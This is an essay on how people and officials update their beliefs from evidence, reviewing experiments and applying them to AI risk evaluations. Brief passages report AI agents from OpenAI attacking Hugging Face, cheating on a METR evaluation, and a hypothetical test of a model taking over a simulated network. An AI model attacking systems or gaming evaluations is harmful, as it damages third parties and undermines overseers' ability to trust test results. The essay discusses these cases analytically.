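*Learning from an Unknown DGP* (Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid, 2026) examines how people respond to a clear message whose reliability is unknown. A DGP, or data-generating process, is the mechanism that produces a message. In the experiment, 377 Americans looked at 160 photographs of faces and gave the probability that each person was over 21. An "AI Assistant" then classified the person as more likely over or under 21, and participants could revise their answers. Accurate answers raised their chance of a bonus. Half the participants were told nothing about the assistant. The other half were told that it was right about 76% of the time, and how often it was right for each age group.

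In 79% of the 60,252 cases, people left their answer unchanged. The average change was larger the more the advice conflicted with their first answer. People who first gave at most a 10% chance that the person was over 21, and then heard "over" from the assistant, raised their estimate from 2.5% to 31.8% on average. Those who started just below 50% moved only about 8 points. People who were already nearly sure and heard the assistant agree moved less than one point on average.

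This is almost the reverse of what Bayes' rule implies. The assistant said "over" for about 83% of the older faces and 30% of the younger ones, a likelihood ratio of 2.75. An answer of "over" should therefore move someone at 2.5% to only 7%, but someone at 45% to 69%. This calculation assumes that the assistant's errors are unrelated to what the person saw in the photograph, which is unlikely to be exactly true. Also, people's first answers fell on the correct side of 50% only 62% of the time, so someone who was 97% sure had good reason to make a large change when contradicted.

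A simple rule fits the averages better than a distorted version of Bayes' rule. People act as if "more likely over 21" means "your probability should be at least 50%". They leave their probability unchanged if it is already that high, and otherwise move it 56% of the way to 50%.

Telling people how accurate the assistant was made almost no difference to how they updated. This suggests that publishing a test's error rates may not be enough to make readers use them. Largely ignoring the assistant's accuracy also cost participants money. Their final answers were right 66% of the time, and 91% of participants would have been more accurate if they had copied the assistant.

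None of this tests how people weigh evidence about AI risk. The AI was giving advice rather than being assessed, the participants spent seconds on each face, and little was at stake. The two situations share, at most, the form of the message. A regulator who reads that a model is "below the threshold", without being told how often such verdicts are wrong, also has a clear message of unknown reliability. If the same pattern held, the verdict would barely change the view of a regulator who already thought the model safe, but would move one who was sure it was dangerous a fair way towards the middle.

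That would bring the two regulators closer together, whereas the readers in the study by Fryer and colleagues moved apart. The likely reason is that "more likely over 21" has only one meaning, while those readers had summaries in which they could find support for either side.

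## How officials revise their beliefs when shown study results

Most participants in the experiments described so far were students or online workers. Only a few experiments have tested people who make policy or advise on it, and these mostly concern aid, schools and city services, not AI. In the most detailed one, *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?* (2023), Vivalt and Coville asked 400 policymakers, aid staff and researchers what effect they expected a programme to have, showed them study results, and then asked again.

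### An experiment at development bank workshops

The World Bank and the Inter-American Development Bank hold week-long workshops where government staff and researchers plan studies of government programmes. Interviewers surveyed attendees during breaks at eight of these workshops between 2017 and 2019. They also interviewed past attendees by video and recruited people at the two banks' headquarters in Washington.

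Only 21% of the 400 participants were policymakers (programme officers, evaluation specialists and mid-level ministry staff). 40% were practitioners, such as operational staff at the two banks or at national aid agencies, and 39% were researchers. Vivalt and Coville argue that senior officials often have no time to read research and rely on briefings from people like these. An adviser who summarises an AI evaluation for a minister has a similar role.

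Only about a third of eligible attendees took part at the workshops, mainly because the breaks were short. Only about one in ten past attendees took part when contacted by email. People who spend a week learning to evaluate programmes are probably keener on evidence than most of their colleagues, so the average official may read studies less carefully than they did.

The main task concerned two imaginary programmes, one giving cash to families and the other providing school meals, in a place where 90% of children were already enrolled in school. Participants used sliders to assign probabilities to possible changes in enrolment, from a fall of 5 percentage points to a rise of 10. They then saw two study results, which the interviewer described as replications, and set the sliders again.

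A computer randomly chose the results each person saw, setting them relative to that person's first guess. Someone who had guessed a rise of 2 points saw results of either 1 and 4 (good news) or 0 and 3 (bad news). Some people saw no confidence intervals, some saw intervals of plus or minus 2 points around each result, and some saw plus or minus 3. Vivalt and Coville did not pay extra for accurate answers, because they worried that officials would be afraid of answering incorrectly.

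### What they believed beforehand

Policymakers expected larger effects than researchers did and spread their probability over a narrower range, even though they said they knew less about the programmes. Practitioners' expectations fell in between.

The policymakers' optimism was not obviously a mistake. Vivalt and Coville compared the guesses with 36 real estimates of how cash transfers affect enrolment. Among the estimates between 0 and 10 points, the mean was 4.4 and the standard deviation 2.7. The policymakers' best guesses were similarly spread, so as a group they covered the plausible range quite well, but each policymaker was too confident that the effect was close to their own guess.

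Policymakers had such narrow priors that their update weight k should have been lower than that of the other two groups, but it was higher. This may be because they were less certain than their slider answers suggested, which would affect how to interpret the rest of the experiment.

### Measuring k

In the biology trial example, the official's k came from Bayes' rule. Vivalt and Coville worked backwards and calculated it from what people did:

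k = (posterior mean − prior mean) / (average study result − prior mean)

A programme officer might put a 20% probability on a rise of 1 point, 60% on 2 points and 20% on 3 points, which gives a prior mean of 2 and a prior variance of 0.4. She then sees results of 1 and 4, which average 2.5, and resets the sliders so that her new mean is 2.3. She has moved 0.3 of the 0.5 points between her prior mean and the average result, so her k is 0.6.

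Under Bayes' rule, she would have revised her belief less. An interval of plus or minus 2 points implies a variance of about 1.04 for each study, or 0.52 for the average of two, so her k should have been 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.52) = 0.43. If the intervals had been plus or minus 3 points, k should have been 0.25.

The two biases produce different patterns in k. If people with good news have a higher k than people with bad news, they are updating asymmetrically. Variance neglect is harder to detect, because a person can respond to the width of an interval but not enough. The officer's k should drop by 0.18 when the intervals widen from 2 to 3. If it drops by only 0.05, she is neglecting variance. Vivalt and Coville therefore calculated each person's Bayesian k and tested whether the gap between this and their actual k depended on the width of the intervals.

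These measurements are very noisy. The two results always averaged half a point above or below the person's first guess, so a slip of a quarter of a point on the sliders changes k by 0.5. Only 55% of the measured values fell between 0 and 1, where k should normally lie. Vivalt and Coville ran each test three ways: on everyone, asking only whether k was above or below a cut-off; on people with a k between −0.5 and 1.5; and on people with a k between 0 and 1. Restricting the sample removes a lot of noise, but it selects people by the behaviour the test is meant to explain.

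### Good news moved people more

In the full sample, good news roughly doubled the odds that someone's k was above 0.5. Among people with a k between −0.5 and 1.5, good news raised k by 0.17. In the strictest group, the increase was 0.08 or less and could easily have been due to chance.

Vivalt and Coville also estimated how much people seemed to overestimate how good the results were. The median overestimate was 0.23 percentage points overall, 0.52 for policymakers, 0.22 for practitioners and 0.18 for researchers. The differences between the groups were not statistically significant, but the sample included only about 84 policymakers, so the experiment could have missed a fairly large difference.

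The pattern could also arise if people tend to give higher estimates the second time they answer, whatever they have just read. They would then seem to follow good news and resist bad news. The experiment had no group that answered twice without seeing any results, so we can't tell how much of the asymmetry comes from this tendency.

### The evidence for variance neglect

The evidence that people neglected the width of the intervals (variance neglect) is weaker. Only one of the three tests, the one on people with a k between 0 and 1, was statistically significant. The result for the full sample was slightly in the opposite direction. When Vivalt and Coville gave the same task to a larger group of online workers, all three tests found variance neglect, so the bias may well be real, and the sample of officials and researchers may have been too small to show it clearly.

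They also estimated λ, a number added to the variance of each study to make the formula match what people did:

k = prior variance / (prior variance + study variance + λ)

People updated as if the studies were much more precise than they were. The median λ was −0.99, and it was clearly below zero for policymakers, practitioners and researchers. A study with an interval of plus or minus 2 points has a variance of 1.04. Subtracting 0.99 leaves 0.05, so a person with the median λ would treat the study as almost perfectly precise.

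A negative λ differs somewhat from variance neglect. For someone with a prior variance of 1.41, the value Vivalt and Coville use in their simulations, k for a single study should be 0.58 if its interval is plus or minus 2 points and 0.38 if it is plus or minus 3. A λ of −0.99 raises these to 0.97 and 0.51. She trusts both studies too much, but the difference between them has grown from 0.20 to 0.45, so by this formula she is more sensitive to the width of the interval than a Bayesian. The experiment therefore gives good evidence that people trusted new results too much, but only limited evidence that they failed to tell precise results from imprecise ones.

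Even the excess trust may be partly an artefact of the sliders. Most people put weight on five or fewer of the 15 values. If they did this to save effort, and their real beliefs covered a wider range, Bayes' rule would have justified larger updates than Vivalt and Coville assumed. This would also help to explain why policymakers updated so readily despite having the narrowest priors.

These participants seem to have given the evidence too much weight, whereas people in urn experiments mostly gave evidence too little. That may be because the evidence here was weak. Augenblick and colleagues found that people overreact to weak evidence, and two imprecise studies whose average is half a point from what someone already believed give her little reason to change her mind.

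### After six studies

Questions in development economics that have more than one study typically have about six. Vivalt and Coville simulated how people with the median biases would update after reading six results like the real ones on cash transfers. These people would expect enrolment to rise by 4.5 points, while a Bayesian with the same prior would expect 4.1. Their 95% credible interval would be 2.2 points wide, compared with 3.2 for the Bayesian.

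The optimism would not fade with more reading, because the simulated person misreads each new study in the same way. Overconfidence shrinks eventually, but in the simulation it was still there after 50 studies. It can do harm long before that, because early studies are often small pilots with impressive but imprecise results, and someone who trusts them too much will have a firm opinion by the time a larger and better study arrives.

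Vivalt and Coville acknowledge that the figures of 4.5 and 2.2 depend on the model and its priors. The figures also come from imaginary school programmes, so they cannot be applied to AI evaluations. But the biology trial can illustrate how the same kind of overconfidence would affect someone reading about AI.

The official in the earlier example should have concluded from the trial that AI makes novices about 1.55 times as likely to succeed, with a 95% interval from 0.91 to 2.64. If she treats the standard error as half its real size, her k rises from 0.71 to 0.91 and her estimate becomes about 1.45, with an interval from 1.07 to 1.96.

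The official's best guess has hardly changed, but her new interval wrongly rules out both no effect and a doubling of novices' success. She now sees less than a 2% chance that AI at least doubles their success, when she should still see about 18%. An official who misreads the trial this way could tell a minister that AI definitely helps novices in the laboratory but definitely doesn't help them very much, although the trial supports neither claim.

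### Deciding where the money goes

The participants seem to have been more careful when they had real money to allocate. In another part of the survey, 308 people divided funds between cash transfers, school meals and further research, knowing that the researchers would pick one person's choices at random and carry them out. This time they saw real results. For cash transfers, some people saw estimates of 1 and 4 points and others saw 2 and 5, with intervals of plus or minus either 2 or 5 points.

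On average, people gave 36% of the money to cash transfers. Those who saw the higher estimates gave cash transfers 7.1 percentage points more, and those who saw the wider intervals gave them 8.4 points less. The people who saw the wider intervals gave most of the difference to research.

So people do notice imprecision, at least when the difference is large. The wide intervals here were two and a half times as wide as the narrow ones, compared with only one and a half times in the belief task. It also seems sensible to spend more on research when the existing evidence is vague. A government could likewise respond to an imprecise AI evaluation by paying for a bigger one.

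A Bayesian would also give a high estimate less influence when it is imprecise. Vivalt and Coville found no sign of this. Higher estimates attracted about as much extra money with wide intervals as with narrow ones, as if people had deducted a fixed penalty for uncertainty. But their result is too imprecise to rule out that wide intervals halved the influence of higher estimates.

### Other ways to show precision

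Vivalt and Coville also tested whether people respond better to other ways of presenting the same study. In a game with 877 online workers, people could spend tokens to see a study's results before guessing a programme's effect. They learned how precise the study was from a 95% confidence interval, a 99% confidence interval or a sample size, chosen to be equivalent. The table shows the average number of tokens they would spend.

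| How people learned the study's precision | Most precise study | Least precise study |
|---|---|---|
| What a Bayesian would pay | 39.8 | 4.9 |
| 95% confidence interval | 22.4 | 17.4 |
| 99% confidence interval | 24.0 | 18.5 |
| Sample size | 25.9 | 14.6 |

A Bayesian would pay about eight times as much for the best study as for the worst. People who saw 95% intervals would pay only 1.3 times as much, and this rose to about 1.8 times with sample sizes. Sample sizes are probably easier to understand, but even with them, people were much less sensitive to precision than they should have been.

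Participants also offered more for a 99% interval than for the equivalent 95% interval, although a 95% interval 5.26 points wide and a 99% interval 6.92 points wide can describe the same study. Many seem to have assumed that the higher percentage meant a better study. These participants were careful, since Vivalt and Coville had excluded the 90% of people who failed their attention checks.

In *Variance neglect*, a blog post about an earlier draft, Vivalt describes a similar problem. When she and Coville gave people one interval and asked them to work out another for the same data, the participants' answers were too wide for small ranges and too narrow for large ones. These preliminary results suggested that people misunderstand confidence intervals rather than ignore or distrust them.

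Sample sizes, like confidence intervals, reflect only chance variation in AI evaluations. Readers could not have learned from them how much METR's result for GPT-5.6 Sol depended on how cheating was scored.

The policymakers, practitioners and researchers took part in a different format test, which used a question about temperature. Some saw only a point estimate. Others also saw a confidence interval, a confidence interval and the interquartile range (which contains the middle half of the values), or both of these and the highest and lowest values. Adding the confidence interval made little difference to how much people revised their beliefs. Adding the interquartile range as well raised k by about 0.08 among people whose k was between 0 and 1.

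Vivalt and Coville suggest that people delivering bad news should include plenty of detail. This may well make readers pay attention, but updating more is not always better. If readers already trust study results too much, extra statistics could make them trust the results even more.

### Does good news always count for more?

Other experiments have produced conflicting results on whether people favour good news. In Barron's *Belief updating*, 222 people in London and Berlin guessed which of two urns a computer was drawing from. One urn had five blue balls and three red, and the other had the reverse. For some participants, one urn was worth £10 and the other only 10 pence, so a ball that pointed to the £10 urn was good news. The others had no financial stake in which urn it was.

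People in Barron's experiment did not favour good news. Those who stood to gain £10 responded in much the same way to balls of each colour, and much like people with no stake. None of the 45 direct comparisons between groups with equivalent information was statistically significant. On average, people's updates were very close to Bayes' rule. Each ball had a likelihood ratio of 5/3, which is close to the strength of evidence at which Augenblick and colleagues found that people switch from overreacting to underreacting.

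Barron found three earlier economics papers in which people responded more to good news, three in which they responded more to bad news, and four with no difference. Psychologists more often report a bias towards good news, though some dispute the methods. The results may differ because people protect their self-image, and so resist bad news about their own intelligence or looks but not about the contents of an urn. But studies of people's beliefs about themselves also have mixed results.

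Programme officials could be somewhere between these cases. Whether school meals work does not affect their bank balance, but it may affect how they feel about their job. An AI evaluation might similarly affect how an official who designed a safety rule, or a developer's employee who helped train a model, feels about their work.

Readers can also differ in which news they count as "good". In *How People Update Beliefs about Climate Change*, Sunstein, Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues (2016) gave people news about how much temperatures are likely to rise. People who were unsure that humans are causing climate change and did not favour an international agreement revised their beliefs when the news was better than expected, but not when it was worse. People who strongly believed in man-made climate change and favoured an agreement revised their beliefs far more when the news was worse than expected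 than when it was better. Sunstein and colleagues conclude that the same mixed evidence could push the two groups further apart.

This looks more like people accepting news that fits what they already think than simple optimism, since less warming is surely better news for both groups. Aydogan, Baillon and colleagues (2025) measured this tendency in an experiment in *How much do we learn?* They found that people misread 19% of the signals that contradicted their priors, and also behaved as if they had missed 28% of all signals, whichever way these pointed.

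Another, more charitable explanation is that people who doubt climate change may distrust scientists who predict more warming, while people who worry about it may distrust anyone who predicts less. Both groups would then be trying to get the right answer but disagreeing about whom to believe. This explanation is hard to distinguish from wishful thinking.

With AI risk, it is often unclear which results count as good news. In the aid experiment, everyone presumably wanted children to go to school. But if a model does very well on a chemistry test, a science ministry may be pleased and a security agency alarmed, and some officials work on both science and security. The biology trial was fairly reassuring about the risk of amateurs making viruses, but disappointing for anyone who hoped AI could train laboratory technicians. Someone who has warned about AI for years might feel vindicated by an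 alarming result, even if they dread what it means.

If officials are generally optimistic, they will all give too little weight to alarming evaluations. If they instead favour news that fits their existing views, worried officials will overreact to alarming evaluations and relaxed ones will dismiss them. To find out which happens, researchers would have to ask each official, before showing her the evaluation, what result she expects and what result she would prefer.

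### Mayors in Brazil

The results so far are about beliefs, but Hjort, Moreira and colleagues (2021), in *How Research Affects Policy*, also measured what officials did afterwards. They worked with a national association of Brazilian municipalities, whose mayors have considerable power over local policy.

The first experiment involved 764 local officials, mostly mayors. Each estimated how much an early childhood programme would improve test scores in their own town. They then learned where one real study had taken place and how many children it had included, and could bid lottery tickets to see its result. The lottery prize was a trip to the United States, and the average bid was worth about $36.

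The officials bid more for larger studies and changed their beliefs more after reading them. By Hjort and colleagues' rough calculations, the officials still responded less to sample size than a Bayesian would. They did not seem to care whether a study came from a rich or a developing country. About a quarter did not change their estimate at all.

Hjort and colleagues found little evidence that officials gave more weight to good news, or to news that agreed with their existing beliefs. This seems to conflict with Vivalt and Coville's result, although neither experiment was very precise on this point. Hjort and colleagues asked for single estimates rather than ranges, so nobody can calculate how much each official should have revised their estimate.

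The second experiment took place at a convention attended by 1,818 mayors. The researchers invited 881 of them, chosen at random, to a 45-minute session about letters that remind people to pay their taxes, which had worked well in several randomised trials. Between 15 and 24 months later, attending had raised the chance that a town was sending such letters by 10 percentage points, from a base of 32%. Since about 38% of the invited mayors came, this implies that the invitation itself raised the chance by about 4 points.

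A single talk still made a difference more than a year later, which is impressive, but the research may not have been the only reason. The session also reminded mayors that unpaid taxes were a problem and told some of them about a policy they had not heard of. Reminder letters are also cheap, easy and uncontroversial, and the studies consistently found that they work. Acting on an AI evaluation is usually harder for officials, because the safeguards it might justify can be expensive, the developer may object to them, and the evidence is rarely as consistent.

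### Local officials in the United States

In a national survey, state and local policymakers moved towards expert evidence whether or not it suited their party (Lee 2021, *Do Policy Makers Listen to Experts?*). Lee showed some of them established expert findings on three policy debates, chosen so that the findings sometimes suited Republicans better and sometimes Democrats. He compared policymakers who saw the findings with others who did not, and compared the same people's views before and after.

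The sample suits this kind of research because Lee drew it at random from a contact list that covers nearly all local governments and state legislative districts with at least 1,000 people. In *Reproducing Do Policymakers Listen to Experts?*, Hicks, Bondi and colleagues found that the published results were almost perfectly replicable. Less encouragingly, Christensen and Moynihan reported in 2024 that politicians resist attempts to correct their biases more than the general public does.

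The officials in Lee's study read conclusions on which experts largely agreed. The study is therefore a good guide to how officials might respond if AI researchers came to agree about a risk. It is less useful for predicting how an official would respond to two contradictory evaluations of the same model.

The newest experiment directly tested how officials judge the quality of evidence. In November 2025, Spohn, Lasky-Fink and Linos (*What policymakers want*, 2026) asked 1,713 employees of American cities and counties, including a few elected officials, which of two imaginary programmes they would recommend, if either. A 15-row table described each pair, with randomly varied details including the size of the effect, the number of people in the study, the method, the cost and the local politics.

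Finding a large effect instead of no effect raised the chance of a recommendation by 28 percentage points. Increasing the study from 20 people to 5,000 raised it by only 3.2 points, and making the result statistically significant raised it by 4.2. Using a randomised experiment instead of a focus group raised it by 2.2 points, a difference that could have been due to chance. Support from local politicians and the public raised it by 8.9 points, more than study size, statistical significance or study design did.

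These officials gave a large effect about the same weight regardless of how the researchers had obtained it, whereas a Bayesian would give it more weight if it came from a better study. This is stronger evidence of insensitivity to study quality than Vivalt and Coville's test on intervals. Large effects even made people rate otherwise identical studies as more trustworthy.

People's recommendations also depended on the units used to describe the effect. In the housing version, the same fall in evictions could be described as 0.5 standard deviations, 1.5 percentage points or 25%, given a starting rate of 6%. People were over 10 points more likely to recommend a programme with a large effect when they saw it as a percentage change than when they saw it in percentage points or standard deviations. Readers of the biology trial could easily react in a similar way, because "40% more successful"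 sounds much more dramatic than a small change in a low success rate.

These findings have some clear weaknesses. Only 0.7% of the people whom Spohn and colleagues emailed took part, their choices had no consequences, and 15 rows is a lot to read carefully. Other officials have also shown more interest in some of these details. Nakajima (2021) found that American education officials preferred larger studies and studies from places like their own. The Brazilian mayors also preferred larger studies, but did not prefer studies from similar places. Like the officials in the newer survey, though, the American officials did not prefer experiments to observational research.

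### Helping officials to read evidence

Vivalt and Coville review four approaches to improving how policy professionals use research, and say that all four had some success. The first is discussing the evidence with others. In *Biased policy professionals* (2019), Banuri, Dercon and Gauri found that practitioners showed several biases when interpreting information and making decisions, and that such discussion could help. The second is decision aids that make it easier to compare what different programmes achieve, which Toma and Bell tested in *Understanding and increasing policymakers' sensitivity to program impact* (2024). The other two are training policymakers in statistics and showing practitioners a combined analysis of several studies instead of one study at a time.

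Combined analyses, group discussion and decision aids address different problems, and some would suit AI evaluations better than others. A combined analysis could stop an adviser from relying on the most striking result, but it needs several comparable tests of the same model, which rarely exist. Discussion could help if one member of the group understands confidence intervals, though it can also make the group overconfident. Decision aids may be the easiest to adapt, because an evaluator can build one into a report. For example, a report on a biology trial could list the chance that AI makes no difference and the chance that it doubles novices' success, so that officials don't have to work these out from an interval.

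## How officials respond to information about AI risk

Researchers have studied how officials respond to evidence about AI far less than how they respond to evidence about aid, schools or tax letters. Most of the AI studies measure officials' attention or opinions, and neither shows how much a particular piece of evidence changed what they believe.

### Emails to state legislators

In *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting*, Schiff and Schiff (2023) tested what gets officials interested in AI policy. In late 2021, about a year before ChatGPT came out, they and an AI think tank emailed all of the roughly 7,300 US state legislators. Some received a story, such as the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams because of facial recognition. Others received facts and a link to a fact sheet, and a control group received only a description of the think tank. Each type of email had one version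 about economic and technological competition and another about ethics, and the researchers assigned the six versions at random.

All six invited the reader to a webinar on AI. An office counted as engaged if someone there clicked on the material, registered for the webinar or attended it. Compared with the control group, expert information raised engagement by 28% and stories raised it by 34%. In a later blog post, Schiff and Schiff put the figure for stories at 30%. The competition and ethics versions did equally well.

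These percentages are increases relative to the control group. If 5% of control offices had engaged, for example, the other two groups would have reached 6.4% and 6.7%. With a third of the offices in each group, the standard error of the gap between facts and stories would be about 0.7 percentage points, more than twice the gap. So the experiment gives good evidence that both kinds of email drew more engagement than a bland one, but it could easily have missed a modest advantage of one kind over the other.

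A click is also weak evidence of a change in belief. A legislator may click because the email worried her, or because she doubts it and wants to check. Often the person clicking will be an aide. The experiment can still show what reaches officials, which matters because they can't update on something they never open.

### Surveys of officials

*How New Issues Become Polarized* (Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, 2026) combines case studies of state laws with a follow-up survey of the same legislators by Schiff and Schiff. Of the 129 who answered, 65% thought it better to start regulating AI now than to wait, with no significant difference between the parties. 73% chose a statement that AI's social and ethical risks are a major concern over one that its benefits are tremendous and its risks manageable. The legislators agreed less about what to do, with 67% of Democrats and 38% of Republicans supporting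 formal government regulation.

The 65% figure has a margin of error of about 8 points by the usual formula, but a much bigger worry is that around 98% of legislators did not answer. Respondents resembled legislators overall in sex and length of service, though they were somewhat more Republican. They may well have been more interested in AI, but nobody could check this.

Legislators from both parties said they would listen to academics. On average, both parties ranked academics and think tanks second out of seven sources on ethical questions about AI, and third on security and competitiveness. Two debates in Colorado are consistent with this. In 2021, no academics testified on a bill about AI in insurance pricing, and it passed on a party-line vote. A year later, six academics testified for limits on facial recognition, and that bill won some Republican support. But the two bills dealt with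 different problems, and ten insurance associations had opposed the first or asked for radical changes to it, so the academics' testimony may not be why the second bill won Republican support.

Legislators who disagree about how big a risk is can still agree to find out more about it, as they did in Idaho in 2019. They were debating a bill on software that helps judges decide whom to release before trial. The bill's supporters warned of racial bias. A representative of defence lawyers replied that this was "a theoretical potential problem", whereas the unfairness of the existing bail system was real. The sponsor then dropped the requirement to show that the software was free of bias but kept the requirement to open it to public inspection, and the bill passed unanimously.

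*Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) reports surveys of local elected officials before and after the release of ChatGPT, with 524 responses in April and May 2022 and 504 in May and June 2023. The officials expressed a mix of concern and optimism about AI's effects on their communities and the country.

With samples of this size, a change of about 6 percentage points in an evenly divided opinion is enough to be statistically significant, but it would not show why the answers had changed. Besides ChatGPT, the officials had lived through the release of GPT-4, a surge of news coverage and, around the time of the second wave, a public statement on extinction risk signed by hundreds of AI researchers and executives. The kind of official willing to answer a survey about AI may also have changed. To isolate the effect of ChatGPT, researchers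 would need a comparable group of officials who had not heard of it, and there can't have been many by mid-2023.

Newer surveys are mostly small or cover only part of the subject. Axios' *Ohio lawmakers use AI, but are unsure how to regulate it* (2026) describes an anonymous poll that 40 members of Ohio's legislature answered in March. Most used AI in their work and thought it made them more efficient, but they had no settled view on how to regulate it or who should do so. Carter's *What Do MPs Currently Trust AI to Do* reports that 67% of the just over 100 British MPs in a YouGov survey were uncomfortable with the spread of AI-generated content. The survey in Mauro's *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* (2026) is closer to the subject of evaluations, because it asked how practitioners weigh the risk of losing control of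 advanced AI against the strategic need to use it.

These surveys describe what officials think, but they cannot show what would change their minds. According to *Regulating AI* (2026), an analysis of reports by state AI committees, little is known even about which factors policymakers consider when they legislate on AI.

### A talk at Harvard

In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) asked people for a probability of AI catastrophe before and after they heard arguments about it. The respondents were audience members at a Harvard book talk in March 2026, not officials. Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke for 13 minutes about his book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Kestin then questioned him for about 35 minutes, raising counterarguments, and the audience asked questions. About 180 people attended, and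 89 completed both surveys.

People estimated the risk by choosing from seven bands, such as "40–60%", and the researchers used the middle of each band. The median estimate rose from 50% to 70%, a move of only one band. The mean rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 61% of people gave the same answer both times. For someone who started at 50.5%, moving to 56.9% corresponds to evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 1.3.

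Kestin and Soares also give a likelihood ratio of 3,734 to 1, which measures something else. Of the 35 people who changed their answer, 29 went up and 6 went down. The ratio compares the hypothesis that people who changed had a 29 in 35 chance of going up with the hypothesis that they were equally likely to go either way:

(29/35)²⁹ × (6/35)⁶ / (1/2)³⁵ ≈ 3,734

This ratio slightly overstates the evidence because the first hypothesis was chosen to fit the data. If we instead treat every possible probability of an upward shift as equally likely beforehand, the ratio is about 590 to 1. Either way, the upward shift was very unlikely to be due to chance.

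It is much less clear what caused the change in answers. No control group answered both surveys without hearing the talk. Some people may have felt pressure to agree with the speaker, although the survey was anonymous. Another 40 people answered only the first survey, and they may have been less impressed than those who stayed to answer the second. The audience had also chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title, and 93% already agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. In a 2023 survey, 1,321 AI researchers gave a median answer of 5% to a similar question about the probability of catastrophe. That question, unlike this one, did not ask them to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded.

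People who knew the subject well moved less:

| Familiarity with the arguments | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

The groups began with similar estimates, so different starting points do not explain the pattern. A Bayesian would expect something like it, because people who have studied a question usually have firmer priors, and these people had probably already heard most of the arguments.

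Another possible explanation is that participants who had just changed their minds decided they hadn't known much beforehand, since the survey asked about familiarity only after the talk. The fall among experts comes from only two people.

A minister newly responsible for AI may know as little about it as the newcomers in this audience, but she would be less likely to have sought out the speaker, and her advisers might arrange for her to hear someone who disagrees. The speaker presented arguments rather than a test result with a range, so even a perfect version of this study would not show how people respond to such a result.

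### California after the veto

Public records can show what evidence officials had when they made decisions. In September 2024, California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers of the largest AI models to take precautions against catastrophic harm. He objected that the bill singled out models by their size and cost without considering how people used them, and he wanted rules based on empirical analysis of where AI capabilities were heading. He also asked three academics and policy experts to lead a report on how to govern AI, and it came out in June 2025.

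*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* has a section on what had changed since the veto, and much of its evidence comes from developers' own evaluations. OpenAI had rated its risk levels as "Medium" for weapons, cybersecurity and autonomy. Anthropic had added safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model needed them. Google said Gemini 2.5 Pro had triggered an early warning for cyberattacks, and a version released within months might reach the critical level. The section also mentions that OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of expert virologists.

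That section gives no interval for any of these results. Most are judgments about a threshold, and their wording hides large differences in the strength of the evidence. "We could not rule it out" could mean a small probability or a large one. Readers also cannot tell how often a model with no dangerous capability would set off Google's early warning, and they need that rate to work out a likelihood ratio.

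The report drew on the history of tobacco, energy and the internet as well as on evaluations. It argued that policy can rest on prediction as well as observed harm, since nobody needs to see a nuclear weapon explode to know it would be destructive. It acknowledged that experts disagree about the most serious AI risks, and took no position on any particular bill. It recommended policies that would produce better evidence, including disclosure by developers, access for outside testers, protection for whistleblowers and a system for reporting harmful incidents.

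In September 2025, Newsom signed SB 53, which requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents, and protects whistleblowers. As in Idaho, legislators could support much of the bill without agreeing on how dangerous the technology was.

The new evidence may have persuaded the governor, but SB 53 was also a lighter bill than SB 1047, so someone whose estimate of the risk had not changed could have vetoed SB 1047 and signed SB 53. Models had also improved between the two decisions, and the politics around the bills differed. Nobody published the governor's probabilities from before and after the report, and one state's experience can't show what would have happened without it.

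### Briefings and incidents

Claims that briefings have persuaded politicians are hard to assess for similar reasons. ControlAI, an advocacy group, briefs British parliamentarians on the dangers of superintelligent AI. *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach* cites an amendment, co-sponsored by 11 MPs from three parties, that would require ministers to report on the possible causes of AI emergencies. At least two of those MPs had already signed up to ControlAI's campaign. The briefings may have led them to act on their concern, or won over some of the others, but measuring the effect would require comparing briefed MPs with similar MPs the group had not briefed.

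Officials often cite expert opinion in public. The British minister Kanishka Narayan was asked how the government was preparing for a loss of control over AI. He replied in March 2026 that many experts take the possibility seriously, and pointed to research by the AI Security Institute, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Such an answer shows how a minister justifies a policy, but gives little indication of how likely he thinks the danger is or which evidence convinced him.

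Incidents attract more attention than written answers, but they are harder to interpret than they look. In July 2026, AI agents from OpenAI attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Such an attack shows that agents can do something harmful outside a test, which should matter a great deal to anyone who thought it practically impossible. But we can't infer much from it about how often agents behave this way unless we know how many opportunities they had.

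Suppose developers run agents a million times. At least one attack is almost certain whether the rate is one attack in 100 runs or one in 100,000, because even the lower rate gives an expected ten attacks. News that an attack has happened therefore has a likelihood ratio of about 1 between these two rates, even though one is a thousand times the other. A count of attacks and runs would easily distinguish the two rates. Evaluations provide such a count, but under artificial conditions, so an official needs both evaluations and reports of actual attacks.

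Reactions to the attack on Hugging Face cannot show how much it changed officials' beliefs. An official who demanded tougher rules afterwards may have been worried for years and now had an example that voters would understand. Another may have become much more worried but said nothing because her party opposed regulation. An official who cites the attack may have found an evaluation more convincing, since an attack is easier to explain in a speech than a confidence interval. To measure the change, someone would have had to ask these officials for their probability estimates before July.

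### An experiment on precision

No published experiment seems to have shown officials the same AI risk result with different degrees of precision. Vivalt and Coville did this with results about school programmes, so the basic methods already exist.

Researchers could ask each official how often she thinks a particular model would take over a simulated company network, how sure she is, and how much she trusts the testers. They could then tell some officials that the model succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and others that it succeeded in 30 of 100, and repeat the questions. A third group would answer twice without seeing any result. This would show how much people's answers change without new evidence, which neither the development aid study nor the Harvard study could measure.

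Bayes' rule makes a clear prediction here. Suppose an official's first estimate is 10%, and she is about as sure of it as if she had seen one success in ten earlier attempts. She can simply add the new attempts to the old ones:

3 of 10: (1 + 3) / (10 + 10) = 20%

30 of 100: (1 + 30) / (10 + 100) ≈ 28%

Her update weight should be 0.50 for the small test and 0.91 for the large one. An official who ignores the number of attempts would give the same answer in both cases.

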